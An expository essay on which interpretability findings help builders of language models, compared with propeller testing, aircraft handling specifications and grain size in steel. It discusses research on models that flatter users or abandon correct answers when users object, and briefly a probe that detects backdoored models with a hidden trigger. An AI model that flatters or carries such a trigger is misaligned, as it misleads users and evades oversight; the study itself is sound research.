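# What Counts as Design-Relevant Knowledge About Neural Network Internals

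## What a builder needs from a finding about a network's internals

A neural network is a computer program that does arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure called training chooses. Nobody writes the rules a chatbot uses to answer a question. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. Interpretability research tries to make those mechanisms intelligible. Researchers can now say a great deal about what happens inside a trained network, but only some of it helps anyone build a better one. The part that helps is design-relevant knowledge, which lets a builder predict the effects of available changes well enough to choose between designs.

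When a language model flatters its user, the numbers it computes internally differ in a regular pattern from those it computes for a plain answer. Researchers call such a pattern a direction. "This direction is active when the model flatters the user" is an observation about the network, and it leaves open what any change would do. "Adding the direction makes the model flatter more" is a causal claim, because someone has altered the network's internals and watched the behaviour change. A builder still cannot do much with it, because builders mostly choose things like training data, which the claim does not cover. "Training data that raises the direction by this much will produce a model that flatters this often" can guide design, because it connects a builder's choice to a result and gives an amount for each.

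### The parts of a network

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. It then revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. A large model has dozens of layers, and each one mostly multiplies and adds. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are called activations, and they change with the input.

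Most present language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe in detail. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token, the network works out how relevant the earlier tokens are and mixes in information from them in those proportions. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's list separately. Both parts add their output to the list and do not replace it. If $h_{\ell}$ is the list after layer $\ell$, then

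$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

The running sum (researchers call it the residual stream) is convenient for an investigator, who can remove one part's contribution and see what changes.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated topics, so researchers look for patterns across many activations at once. Suppose a model had only three activations, with the values 3, 5 and 1, and the flattery direction were (1, 0, −1). Multiplying them pair by pair and adding the results gives 3 + 0 − 1 = 2, which is the strength of the flattery pattern on that input. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found a direction for praise in real models by taking the average activations over replies that praised the user and subtracting the average over replies that did not. Not everything in a network is represented as a direction.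 Barez and colleagues list a number of counterexamples, and regard the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Training starts from arbitrary weights. It runs the network on some examples, measures the output's error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce that error. The learning rate controls the size of the shift. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training stages for a chatbot. Pre-training uses a huge amount of miscellaneous text. Fine-tuning, a general word for any later and smaller round of training, then uses curated instructions and good responses to them. Preference training follows, using pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. A design variable is anything the builder can set, such as the data, the number of layers, the learning rate, or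 even an individual weight, whereas activations result from those choices.

### Probing, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier. Researchers run a model on labelled examples, record its activations, and train the probe to predict the label from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the label, but this alone does not show whether the rest of the network uses that information.

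A successful probe can also mislead about what the information is. In one experiment in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), the activations did not contain the concept that the probe was meant to find. The probe scored about 50%, no better than guessing, when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, but its accuracy rose as the two became more correlated, even though the concept was still absent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar failure in probes that seemed to detect whether a sentence was true. They did badly on negated sentences, and had probably detected something that merely accompanied truth in the original examples. Researchers disagree about how much a failed probe shows. The same paper takes the failure of every attempted probe as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is missing,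 while Barez and colleagues count "low accuracy, therefore not there" among the misuses of probing, since the probe may just be too simple.

Ablation means switching off part of a network, by replacing its activations with zeros, averages or values from another input, and measuring how the behaviour changes. If a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly before the ablation and 20% after it, the part accounted for three-quarters of the performance on those questions. The comparison should include random parts of the same size, because removing almost any large piece does some damage. An investigator learns much less when nothing changes, because another part may hold the same information or take over the same function. The reverse experiment switches off everything except the chosen parts to test whether they are enough alone, and Barez and colleagues say they usually account for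 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. An investigator can also ablate a direction instead of a component, to test whether the model uses a feature that a probe has found. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies of this kind. Some conclude that probes can find features the model uses, while others conclude that they do not always do so.

In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model is running:

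$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. With the three activations above and $\alpha = 2$, the list (3, 5, 1) becomes (5, 5, −1), and the flattery score goes from 2 to 6. If the behaviour moves as well, the direction has a causal influence on it. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered three models along their praise directions. The share of replies that praised the user rose by 3.9 percentage points in Qwen3-4B, 9.3 in Qwen3-30B and 38.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the layers at which they tried it. They also tracked how often the model agreed with the user, rightly or wrongly. In the two Qwen models that hardly moved; in the Llama model it shifted by 7.9 points, so the effect was less clean there.

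That is good, though limited, evidence for the middle statement about flattery. The researchers inserted the praise in their examples themselves, and they had no test set of flattery from ordinary conversation. Steering can be brittle, and a direction that works on one kind of text may not work on another. Successful steering also does not show how the model normally produces the behaviour, since the added direction may act on several features at once. The experiment did not involve training the models, so a builder cannot use its numbers to predict how much a model would flatter after training on one dataset instead of another.

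### Five tests

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve other practical goals, such as better network design. A finding could therefore meet the definition by predicting behaviour well, yet not help a builder make any design choice. For builders, it is useful to split the definition into five tests: prediction, intervention, setting, range and gain.

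For a finding to pass the test of prediction, someone must be able to use it to predict a result before anyone has seen it. Explanations after the fact are easy to produce, because a network has so many activations that some pattern will nearly always fit. A curve fitted to finished experiments is better, but it is still not a forecast. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, though their finding is about behaviour rather than internals. They studied how often a model gives in when a user objects to its correct answer to a factual question. The rate depended on which models had written the preferred and rejected responses for preference training. Across 15 trained models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' own rates of giving in accounted for about three-quarters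 of the variation ($R^2 = 0.76$). That result was a fit to finished experiments, but they then trained on responses from a mixed pool of writers, computed the ratio from weighted averages, and found that the relationship still held, which is closer to a prediction.

The intervention test requires that changing the internal part changes the behaviour in the way the finding stated. A general loss of competence does not count. The praise directions pass, more convincingly in the Qwen models than in Llama. However, passing does not guarantee control. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm it causally, and still be unable to control the associated behaviour reliably.

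A finding passes the setting test if it bears on a design variable. The result of Blank and colleagues does so directly, because a builder picks the models that write the responses. When a large Qwen model wrote the preferred responses and a small one wrote the rejected responses, the trained model gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the roles were swapped. A finding about an internal direction usually also needs to be linked to something in the training. Yang and colleagues scored whole training datasets by how strongly they activate a sycophancy direction, but they stress that such scores are not definitive evidence of causation. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, tested causation for a related measure by altering the highest-ranked training examples and retraining, which made the unwanted behaviour less common.

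Some findings about a network's internals give a builder a design variable directly. If a builder leaves a steering direction switched on in the finished product, its strength $\alpha$ is one such variable. A builder can also put a probe into a product as a monitor. Barez and colleagues describe one by MacDiarmid and others for models with a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour. Given one triggered input and one ordinary input at random, the probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99 times in 100. A builder can use this monitor without knowing whether the model uses the direction the probe reads. The finding helps whoever builds the monitor, but it does not show how to train a model without the trigger.

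A finding passes the test of range when someone has established where it holds and where it fails, so that a builder can work within those limits. The rule about response writers carried over to another family of models, Tülu 3, and to six other methods of preference training. With ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, sycophancy rose by less than half as much. Some internal findings also have a known range. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed directions for traits such as sycophancy within the first 0.22% of pre-training and could still use them to steer the finished model.

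A finding's range also depends on how the behaviour was measured. Blank and colleagues report that preference training took the open model OLMo 3 from 12% to 32% on their measure. Yang and colleagues tested the same stages of the same model on giving in to objections and found a rise from 60.5% to 63.8%. The first group used multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, and objected in eleven different wordings. The second used mathematical and medical questions and up to four rounds of increasingly elaborate rebuttal. Both results may be right, but someone deciding whether to rework the preference data would draw opposite conclusions from them. A claim about how often a model will flatter is therefore incomplete without the test used and the exact behaviour measured. Vennemeyer and colleagues could change praise and mistaken agreement separately, so a rule about models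 giving in to objections may not apply to flattery.

Gain is probably the hardest test to pass. It requires that a finding help a builder decide better than a baseline, the simplest competing method that doesn't look inside the network. Barez and colleagues complain that many interpretability papers omit the baseline or treat it inadequately. The baseline does better on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to objections. Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with Xiao and Aranguri's method, removing up to 60,000 training examples flagged as suspect from their activations, but it barely fell. They acknowledge that the method works on other behaviours. Here the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, and a builder who measured how often the two response writers give in would have known what to change.

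These five tests are provisional and may need revision in light of the cases. The intervention test looks the most doubtful, because an internal measurement might warn a builder that a training run is going wrong even if no one had shown that it causes anything, just as a barometer is useful to a sailor who cannot change the weather.

A finding can also fail all five and still have scientific value. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) grades research by how precisely it recommends an action and how well anyone has tested that action, but it still treats exploratory work that recommends no action as imperative for the field. Sharkey and colleagues ask what people might learn about protein folding from a network that predicts protein structure. The answer could be new to biologists without helping anyone build the next network.

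## How aircraft engineers obtained knowledge for design

Aircraft builders in the 1910s had to choose propellers without a theory accurate enough to predict how well a given shape would work. They also wanted aircraft that pilots could control easily, but nobody could define "easily" in numbers. Researchers solved both problems well enough for design, and the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti examined how in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Many of the original reports come from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government body that later became NASA.

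### The propeller tests at Stanford

A propeller blade works like a narrow wing that travels in a circle. A designer has to choose the propeller's diameter and pitch, and the width, outline and cross-section of its blades. The pitch is the distance the propeller would move forward in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood.

William Durand and E. P. Lesley tested 48 wooden models at Stanford University, each three feet in diameter. Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* (1918), lists the five features that they varied:

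| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Pitch divided by diameter | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Pitch along the blade | uniform, variable |
| Average blade width divided by radius | 0.15, 0.20 |
| Outline of the blade | nearly straight, curved and tapering |
| Driving face (the side that pushes the air) | flat, cambered |

The models covered every combination, 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48. Vincenti calls this method parameter variation. An engineer changes the features of a device, or its operating conditions, in regular steps and measures its performance each time. Testing every combination requires many models, but it shows whether the effect of one feature depends on the others. For instance, 24 pairs of models differed only in the driving face. Blades with a cambered face absorbed 11% to 35% more power than those with a flat face, and the difference was larger for narrow blades than for wide ones.

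For each test, the engineers mounted a model propeller in a wind tunnel and set the wind to a nearly steady speed, usually about 30 or 40 miles per hour. They ran the propeller at a series of rotation rates, from one that produced no thrust up to one that produced 50 or 60 pounds. At each rate they recorded the wind speed, rotation rate, thrust, air density and torque, the turning effort that drives the propeller. The propeller's shaft could slide forwards, which let them measure the thrust with a balance. They found the torque from the twist of a spring in the drive shaft, which they measured by moving an electrical contact until they heard a click in a telephone receiver.

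These readings describe a three-foot propeller in a particular wind. To make them useful for other sizes and speeds, Durand combined them into dimensionless numbers, which are ratios in which the units cancel. The one that describes the operating conditions is now called the advance ratio,

$$J = \frac{V}{nD},$$

where $V$ is the forward speed, $n$ the number of revolutions per second and $D$ the diameter. A propeller with $J = 0.7$ moves forward by 0.7 of its own diameter in each turn. The tip of a blade travels round at a speed of $\pi n D$ while the aircraft moves forward at $V$, so $J$ fixes the angle at which the tip meets the air, and the same goes for every other point along the blade. Two propellers of the same shape and the same $J$ should therefore produce similar patterns of flow.

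The other ratio describes the result. Aerodynamic force usually grows with the density of the air $\rho$, the area, and the square of the speed. For a propeller the speed is proportional to $nD$ and the area to $D^2$, so the thrust $T$ should grow with $\rho (nD)^2 D^2$. Dividing by this gives the thrust coefficient,

$$C_T = \frac{T}{\rho n^2 D^4}.$$

Durand divided by $\rho V^2 D^2$ instead, and multiplying his coefficient by $J^2$ converts it to this one. With either version, a single curve gives the thrust of a given shape at every value of $J$, and a second curve does the same for the torque $Q$. The two curves also give the efficiency, which is the useful power, $TV$, divided by the power supplied, $2\pi nQ$.

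In Durand's example, an eight-foot propeller of the first shape turns 1,200 times a minute on an aircraft flying at 72 miles per hour at 3,000 feet, which gives $J = 0.66$. The designer reads the two coefficients for that value of $J$ from the chart, combines them with the diameter, speed and air density, and gets 347 pounds of thrust, 393 pound-feet of torque, 89.5 horsepower and an efficiency of 74%.

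More often a designer knows the engine's power and rotation rate, and the speed and height at which the aircraft should fly, and wants to find the propeller's diameter. Durand drew a second set of charts, with logarithmic scales, for this problem and nine other combinations of known and unknown quantities. By using the charts for several propeller shapes, a designer could compare their diameters and efficiencies and pick one without building any of them.

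The best shape sometimes depended on how the propeller would be used. Flat-faced blades were markedly more efficient than cambered ones, but cambered blades generally gave more thrust at the same $J$, which might matter if the aircraft had no room for a larger propeller. High pitch gave the highest maximum efficiency, but low pitch did better at very low $J$, as at the start of a take-off. Uniform pitch was slightly more efficient than variable pitch in most pairs, but Durand had tried only one way of varying the pitch along the blade, and he pointed out that another might do better.

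None of this required anyone to calculate how the air moved around the blades. One theory treated each short piece of a blade as a small wing and used measurements from wing tests. *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, by Durand and Lesley, examines how closely this theory agreed with their tests of model propellers. They found the state of the corrections it needed, including those for speed and interference, "far from satisfactory".

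Other researchers also tried to explain the test results. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* compares the speed of the air behind the propeller with the speed of the blade tips, each divided by the speed of flight. Under flight conditions the points lie on a straight line. The line's slope depends mainly on the effective width of the blades, and its position depends mainly on the effective pitch. An engineer could estimate both for a new propeller of a similar type, so the measurements led to a simple theory that helped with design.

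### From a three-foot model to a full-size propeller

Suppose a designer wants a nine-foot propeller that will turn 22.5 times a second on an aircraft flying at 150 feet per second, or about 100 miles per hour. Its advance ratio is 150/(22.5 × 9) = 0.74. A three-foot model turning at the same rate has the same advance ratio in a wind of 50 feet per second, because 50/(22.5 × 3) is also 0.74. If the thrust coefficient carries over and the air has the same density, then

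$$\frac{T_{\text{full}}}{T_{\text{model}}} = \left(\frac{9}{3}\right)^4 = 81.$$

If the model pulls with 5 pounds, the full-size propeller should pull with 405.

The coefficient carries over only if nothing else that depends on size or speed affects the flow much. Durand discusses three things that might: the viscosity of the air (its resistance to shearing), its compressibility, and the bending of the blades under load.

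For viscosity to have the same effect on the model and the full-size propeller in the same air, the product of speed and diameter must be the same for both. In the example this product is nine times larger for the full-size propeller, so the model would need a wind of 450 feet per second, or just over 300 miles per hour. Durand had planned his tunnel for speeds not much above 60 miles per hour. The model would also have to turn 202.5 times a second to keep $J$ at 0.74. Its blade tips would then move at about 1,900 feet per second, well above the speed of sound (roughly 1,100), and compressibility would cause a much worse error than the one from viscosity that the engineer had removed.

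Compressibility matters when the blades approach the speed of sound. The tips of the nine-foot propeller move at about 636 feet per second, and those of the model at only 212. An engineer with a fast enough tunnel could match both the tip speed and the advance ratio by running the model at an airspeed of 150 feet per second and 67.5 turns per second. The full-size thrust would then be 9 times the model's instead of 81 times. If both propellers were made of the same material, their blades would also bend to the same shape.

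Durand showed that all the conditions hold at once only when the model is as big as the original. Anyone who scales up from a small propeller or neural network therefore has to decide which quantities to keep equal and which differences to accept. Durand thought that he could ignore viscosity, because the air around a propeller is so turbulent, and that the other two effects were often small. But he wrote that only experience could justify the procedure.

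He already had some evidence from four models of the same shape, with diameters from 30 to 48 inches, which gave nearly the same coefficients at the same $J$. But the largest was only 1.6 times the size of the smallest. A better test came in 1924, when Lesley supervised flights with five full-size propellers on a Vought VE-7 at speeds from 50 to 135 miles per hour. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model Tests* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) reports that the efficiencies in flight were close to those of the models. Thrust and power absorbed were both 6% to 10% higher in flight than the model tests indicated. Efficiency depends on the ratio of thrust to power, so the errors largely cancelled.

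Some of the difference may come from the measurements. The engineers did not measure thrust directly in flight but calculated it from the aircraft's drag, which they had measured in glides. They took the power from a ground calibration of the engine, and the engine lost about 3.5% of its power between the first calibration and the last. A designer could still trust the charts when comparing the efficiency of shapes, and leave a margin of up to a tenth on thrust and power. Weick (1926), in *Propeller Design*, built a simple design system from tests on another family of models, with adjustments for tip speed and the body of the aircraft.

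### How pilots' "feel" became a specification

Propeller designers knew what to measure, but it was less clear what to measure for an aircraft's handling. Pilots could tell whether an aircraft handled well, but words like "heavy" gave designers little to work with. In the 1930s Edward Warner, while advising Douglas on the DC-4 airliner, wrote the first American set of requirements for handling. Hartley Soulé ran a flight study along the lines Warner suggested, which NACA published as *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1940). Several of the requirements needed revision, but there were too few measurements from other aircraft to revise them properly.

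NACA therefore began a larger programme, which Robert Gilruth describes in *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1943). The researchers first developed instruments and a test procedure for measuring characteristics that might affect handling. By 1941 they had fully tested 16 aircraft of various types. They compared the measurements with the pilots' opinions to find out which measurements mattered and what they could reasonably require. They also studied which design features influenced the measured characteristics.

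One of the resulting measures is stick force per g. When a pilot pulls the stick back, the elevator (a hinged surface on the tail) moves, the nose rises and the flight path curves. The wings must then carry more than the aircraft's weight. In a level turn with the wings banked at 60°, for example, they carry twice the weight, which is 1 g more than in straight flight. If the pilot must pull with 5 pounds of force to hold that turn, the stick force is 5 pounds per g.

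Gilruth set the upper limit at 6 pounds of pull per g for lighter types and 50 for transports and heavy bombers. Fighter pilots found anything above 6 heavy, but a transport does not have to manoeuvre continuously, so a much larger force was acceptable. There was also a lower limit, because a pilot might break an aircraft whose controls were too light. The pilot had to need a steady pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the highest load that the structure could safely bear. For a fighter with a limit of 9 g, which is 8 g more than in straight flight, that comes to 30/8, or about 4 pounds per g, so its designer had to aim for a value between 4 and 6.

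The force also had to increase in proportion to the acceleration, so that the pilot could judge how hard to pull. In a manoeuvrable aircraft, the stick had to move back at least 4 inches to take the wings from low to maximum lift. Landing could not require a force of more than 35 pounds with a stick or 50 with a wheel. These limits were 80% of what a pilot could apply with one hand.

Some quantities that engineers could measure and analyse turned out not to matter to pilots. After a disturbance, an aircraft may slowly gain and lose speed in a long oscillation called the phugoid. Because this motion is so slow, its characteristics did not correlate with how efficiently pilots could fly the aircraft, and Gilruth set no requirement for damping it. A much faster oscillation makes flight in rough air unpleasant and is dangerous in a dive. Gilruth required this one to disappear within one cycle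 after the pilot moved the elevator and let go.

A specification gives the designer a target but no way to reach it, so on its own it would fail the setting test. Gilruth often supplied the way to reach it too. For instance, a designer can make the fast oscillation die out sooner by reducing the control system's moment of inertia or adding more weight to balance the elevator.

Gilruth based the limits on 16 aircraft and the opinions of pilots used to the aircraft of the time, and he expected to revise them. Later aircraft with automatic systems between the pilot and the control surfaces responded in new ways, so engineers had to look for new criteria. Even so, the limits are much better evidence than a single test pilot's judgement, because anyone with the instruments can check whether a new aircraft meets them.

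### Vincenti's categories, and whether they leave out methods

Vincenti used cases like these to argue that engineering knowledge is more than applied science. *What Engineers Know* (Pitt, 2001) explains Vincenti's reasoning that defining technology as applied science cannot account for things like the pyramids or Roman roads, which people built without applied science. Pitt goes further and claims that engineering knowledge is more reliable than scientific knowledge, because engineers can keep using handbook results wherever the right conditions hold, while scientific claims depend on a theory that may be replaced.

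The propeller tests support Vincenti better than they support Pitt. Designers could use the charts without a complete theory of the flow, but someone had to establish the right conditions, and Durand did so with a piece of physics, the theory of dimensions. Without it, he would not have known which differences between the model and the full-size propeller mattered.

Vincenti divided design knowledge into six categories, which Tremblay (2001) briefly defines in *Software design knowledge and Vincenti's categories of engineering knowledge*. One category, fundamental design concepts, covers how a device works and how engineers normally arrange it. For Durand's propellers, the working principle was that a blade produces force as a wing does, and the normal arrangement was a pair of blades on a hub. Designers may take these concepts for granted and never state them.

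Criteria and specifications turn a general aim into a numerical target, as Gilruth did with stick force per g. Vincenti thought the key knowledge here was which criteria to use, as in the decision to leave out the phugoid. Theoretical tools include mathematics and established science, such as the theory of dimensions behind the advance ratio, and rougher theories that engineers use only for calculation. Quantitative data can describe how things are, like Durand's charts, or prescribe how they should be, like a safety factor. The categories overlap, so Gilruth's 30-pound minimum could count as either a specification or prescriptive data.

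Practical considerations are things engineers learn on the job and seldom write down. Durand assumed from general experience that a three-foot propeller would work normally in a stream of air 5.5 feet wide. When he narrowed the stream to check, the thrust hardly changed at 5 feet but was 6% to 7% too high at 4 feet. Vincenti observed that this kind of knowledge often moves to another category once someone records it, and here Durand's measurements turned a rule of thumb into quantitative data.

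Design instrumentalities, the last category, are the procedures, ways of thinking and skills of judgement that engineers use to design. Examples are knowing how to use Durand's charts to find a propeller's diameter from an engine's power, and knowing which shapes are worth trying.

Stacey, Eckert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* that methods do not fit any of the six categories and should form their own. They define a method as an explicit account of how to achieve a certain kind of result. It has a central idea and a procedure, often with particular tools and ways of representing information, and it is meant for a certain range of problems. Parameter variation fits this description well. Its procedure is to choose the features, build the models, test them and plot the coefficients, and an engineer can learn it without knowing anything about propellers.

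Other readers of Vincenti seem to find room for methods in his last category, which would leave no gap. Tremblay put every method of software design there, and de Vries, in *The Nature of Technological Knowledge*, describes the category as "procedural knowledge". The disagreement is partly about how broad a category should be, but it is useful in practice to keep methods separate from judgement, because people can write a method down and pass it on, and others may then use it where it does not work. Stacey and colleagues mention Six Sigma, a set of methods for reducing variation in manufacturing, which companies later applied to product development. One company measured the distance between desks to see who might be talking to whom, and claimed it gained useful insights.

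Parameter variation has limits too. Five features gave Durand 48 models, but ten features with two values each would have required 1,024.

De Vries raises a different concern, that Vincenti drew his categories from aeronautics alone. He also reports Günther Ropohl's view that the categories omit knowledge of how technical and social factors interact. Tremblay applied the categories to software design and found very little knowledge that belonged under specifications or quantitative data. He suggested that the field might not yet be mature.

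## How grain size in steel became a design variable

Durand could draw a propeller blade and have someone carve it to the drawing, but a steelmaker cannot shape the inside of a steel bar this way. Steel, which is mostly iron with a little carbon, consists of small crystals, called grains, that point in different directions. Their size depends on the composition of the steel and on how the steelmaker heats, rolls and cools it, much as a network's internals depend on its data and training. To use grain size in design, an engineer has to know which treatment produces a given size and how that size affects the finished steel.

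### Sorby's microscope

Henry Clifton Sorby, an independent scientist in the steelmaking town of Sheffield, had studied thin slices of rock under the microscope before he turned to metals in 1863. Light does not pass through steel, so he ground a piece flat, polished it and put it in dilute nitric acid. The acid dissolved some constituents faster than others, which left the structure in enough relief that he could ink the surface and print from it. By September 1864 he had photographs to show the British Association, a national scientific society. He explained that a few constituents, in different proportions and arrangements, produced the many varieties of iron and steel.

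In the biographical article *Sorby, Henry Clifton*, the historian Cyril Stanley Smith calls this paper the true foundation of metallography, the study of the structure of metals. But only an abstract appeared in print, nobody followed it up, and Sorby moved on to other subjects. He gave his first full account of the work in 1882 and published it in 1887. Until then, his pictures were accurate but had little practical use, like many present findings about what single neurons respond to.

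Edyvean and Hammond (1997), in *The metallurgical work of Henry Clifton Sorby and an annotated catalogue*, suggest that lighting was part of the problem. An opaque specimen needs light from above, but at high magnification the lens sits too close to the surface to leave room for a mirror. By January 1866 the instrument maker Richard Beck had solved this with a thin piece of glass above the lens that reflected light down through it. Microscopists used it on insect scales, but Sorby did not try it on steel until the autumn of 1885. He then examined the specimens he had prepared twenty years earlier, using magnifications of up to 650 times. One constituent, now known as pearlite, turned out to consist of alternating layers of iron and an iron-carbon compound, visible as lines 1/60,000 of an inch apart, or about 0.4 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

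Edyvean and Hammond believe that metallurgy would have advanced much sooner if Sorby had made and published these observations in the 1860s. That is plausible, though a picture of pearlite does not show how strong the steel is. By 1885 other researchers, including Dmitry Chernov in Russia and Adolf Martens in Germany, had stirred interest in the structure of metals without knowing of Sorby's early work. By 1900, according to Smith, metallurgists had catalogued the structures of many alloys by composition and heat treatment. The catalogues gave them some idea of how to produce a particular structure.

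To relate the structure to strength, they also needed to describe it with a number. Emil Heyn, another German metallurgist, introduced the method of drawing a line across the image and counting the grains it crosses. If a line representing 1 millimetre of metal crosses 40 grains, their average width along the line is 25 micrometres.

### The Hall–Petch relation

The yield strength of a metal is the stress, or force per unit area, at which it begins to deform permanently. Engineers usually give it in megapascals (MPa), and one megapascal is one newton per square millimetre. Researchers were already comparing the strength of brass with its grain size in 1919, but the relation now in most textbooks comes from papers by E. O. Hall in 1951 and N. J. Petch in 1953:

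$$\sigma_y = \sigma_0 + \frac{k}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Here $\sigma_y$ is the yield strength and $d$ is the average grain diameter. The constant $\sigma_0$ is the strength the metal would have with very large grains, and $k$ measures how much strength smaller grains add.

*The Hall-Petch effect as a manifestation of the general size effect* (Li, Bushby and Dunstan, 2015) describes the original experiments. Hall used measurements on wires of three kinds of mild (low-carbon) steel, which had been heated in a vacuum to give them different grain sizes. Petch tested mild steel and two kinds of iron, in specimens ranging from single crystals to 8,000 grains per square millimetre, or grains about 11 micrometres across. He was mainly interested in brittle fracture, but he also plotted yield strength against $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the grain diameter, and fitted one straight line to all three metals.

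For mild steel, typical published constants are $\sigma_0 = 70$ MPa and $k = 0.74$ MPa·√m. With grains of 100 micrometres, or 0.0001 metres, the strength is

$$70 + \frac{0.74}{\sqrt{0.0001}} = 70 + 74 = 144 \text{ MPa}.$$

With grains of 25 micrometres it is

$$70 + \frac{0.74}{\sqrt{0.000025}} = 70 + 148 = 218 \text{ MPa}.$$

Reducing the diameter to a quarter doubles the second term, and the steel becomes about half as strong again.

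A designer needs the value of $k$ for the particular steel being used. If $d$ is in micrometres, the value above becomes 740 MPa·√µm. *Effect of Grain Boundary Segregation of Interstitial Elements on Hall–Petch Coefficient* (Takaki, Akama and colleagues, 2014) reports a value of only 150 in steels with almost no dissolved carbon or nitrogen. Adding up to 60 parts per million of dissolved carbon raised it to 600, while nitrogen had no significant effect. Reducing the grain size from 100 to 25 micrometres would add 15 MPa to the strength of the first steel and 60 MPa to that of the second. A designer who used the second steel's $k$ for the first would expect four times the real improvement.

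### How steelmakers set the grain size

The easiest change to make is to enlarge the grains. When steel is hot, atoms jump across the boundary from one grain to the next, and some grains grow while others disappear. Meier (2004), in *The Hall-Petch Relationship*, a set of instructions for a student experiment, gives a formula for this growth. In the simplest case, at a fixed temperature, it becomes

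$$d^2 - d_0^2 = Ct,$$

where $d_0$ is the initial diameter, $t$ the time and $C$ a constant that increases with temperature. Suppose that grains grow from 10 to 20 micrometres in an hour. Then $C$ is 400 − 100 = 300, and they will reach 40 micrometres after (1,600 − 100)/300 = 5 hours. The range available is wide. In one experiment that Li and colleagues review, heating stainless steel at temperatures from 900 to 1,300°C gave grains from 3.1 to 104 micrometres.

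Making the grains smaller takes more work. The steelmaker can roll the metal to deform the existing grains, then heat it until new ones replace them, a process called recrystallisation. Stopping the heating soon afterwards keeps the new grains small. Niels Hansen used a similar process on copper. He drew it cold, recrystallised it at 300–400°C, and heated some of it again at 500–600°C to enlarge the grains, producing specimens with grains of 8.5, 25 and 60 micrometres.

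Cooling affects grain size because very hot steel has a different crystal structure, and new grains form when it changes to the ordinary one. Faster cooling, up to a point, starts more of these grains before any can grow large. Small additions of other elements can also keep grains small. Vanadium, for instance, hinders grain growth during heat treatment. *Effects of Nb Content on the Microstructure and Mechanical Properties* examines a high-strength steel with three different amounts of niobium. The relevant crystal blocks were on average 0.78, 0.75 and 0.58 micrometres wide, and the researchers used the Hall–Petch relation to calculate that blocks of these sizes added 135.5, 138.5 and 157.6 MPa to the strength, respectively. Because these contributions were calculated from the relation, they don't test it.

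With both links in place, an engineer can work backwards from a specification. Rearranging the relation gives

$$d = \left(\frac{k}{\sigma_y - \sigma_0}\right)^2.$$

If the steel has to reach 218 MPa, the grains should be (0.74/148)² metres, or 25 micrometres, across. The engineer then looks for a combination of rolling, heating and cooling that produces grains of that size.

The experiments resemble Durand's parameter variation, except that nobody could change the grain size directly. The rolling and heating used to change it can also change the metal's purity and the directions in which its grains point. *Six Decades of the Hall-Petch Effect* (Cordero, Knight and Schuh, 2016) attributes much of the scatter between studies to such differences. In niobium, for example, estimates of $\sigma_0$ ranged from 40 to 170 MPa, mainly because some samples contained more oxygen and nitrogen than others.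 The relation is therefore less reliable when an engineer moves from one batch or process to another.

As a baseline, a steelmaker could ignore the grains and plot strength directly against heating temperature. For a single steel with a fixed routine, this might work just as well. Grain size is more useful when several treatments are possible, because one curve can then cover different combinations of rolling, time and temperature, as long as the treatments' other effects on strength are small or the engineer allows for them.

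Toughness, the resistance to cracking, matters as well as strength. *Elucidating the dual role of grain boundaries as dislocation sources and obstacles* describes the evidence on how grain size affects toughness as inconsistent. Some experiments found that smaller grains made a metal tougher, but another found that they made brass less tough and had no effect on iron. An engineer who chooses a grain size for strength therefore still has to test for toughness, even though *Novel Approach of Nanostructured Bainitic Steels' Production* repeats a common claim that refining the grains is the only way to improve both at the same time.

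### Very small grains and the unsettled explanation

The relation cannot hold at every grain size. Cordero and colleagues estimate $\sigma_0$ at 800 MPa and $k$ at 1,000 MPa·√µm for tungsten. With these values, the relation gives a strength of 10,800 MPa for grains of 10 nanometres (0.01 µm), above the theoretical limit of about 10,000 MPa. There is considerable evidence that metals become weaker as their grains shrink below about 10 to 20 nanometres, because deformation then happens mainly at the boundaries. But some of the weak samples were badly made, and Cordero and colleagues doubt that anyone can demonstrate the effect conclusively in a pure metal, because such small grains grow so readily. Boundaries can also weaken a hot metal, Meier notes, so larger grains may be better at high temperatures.

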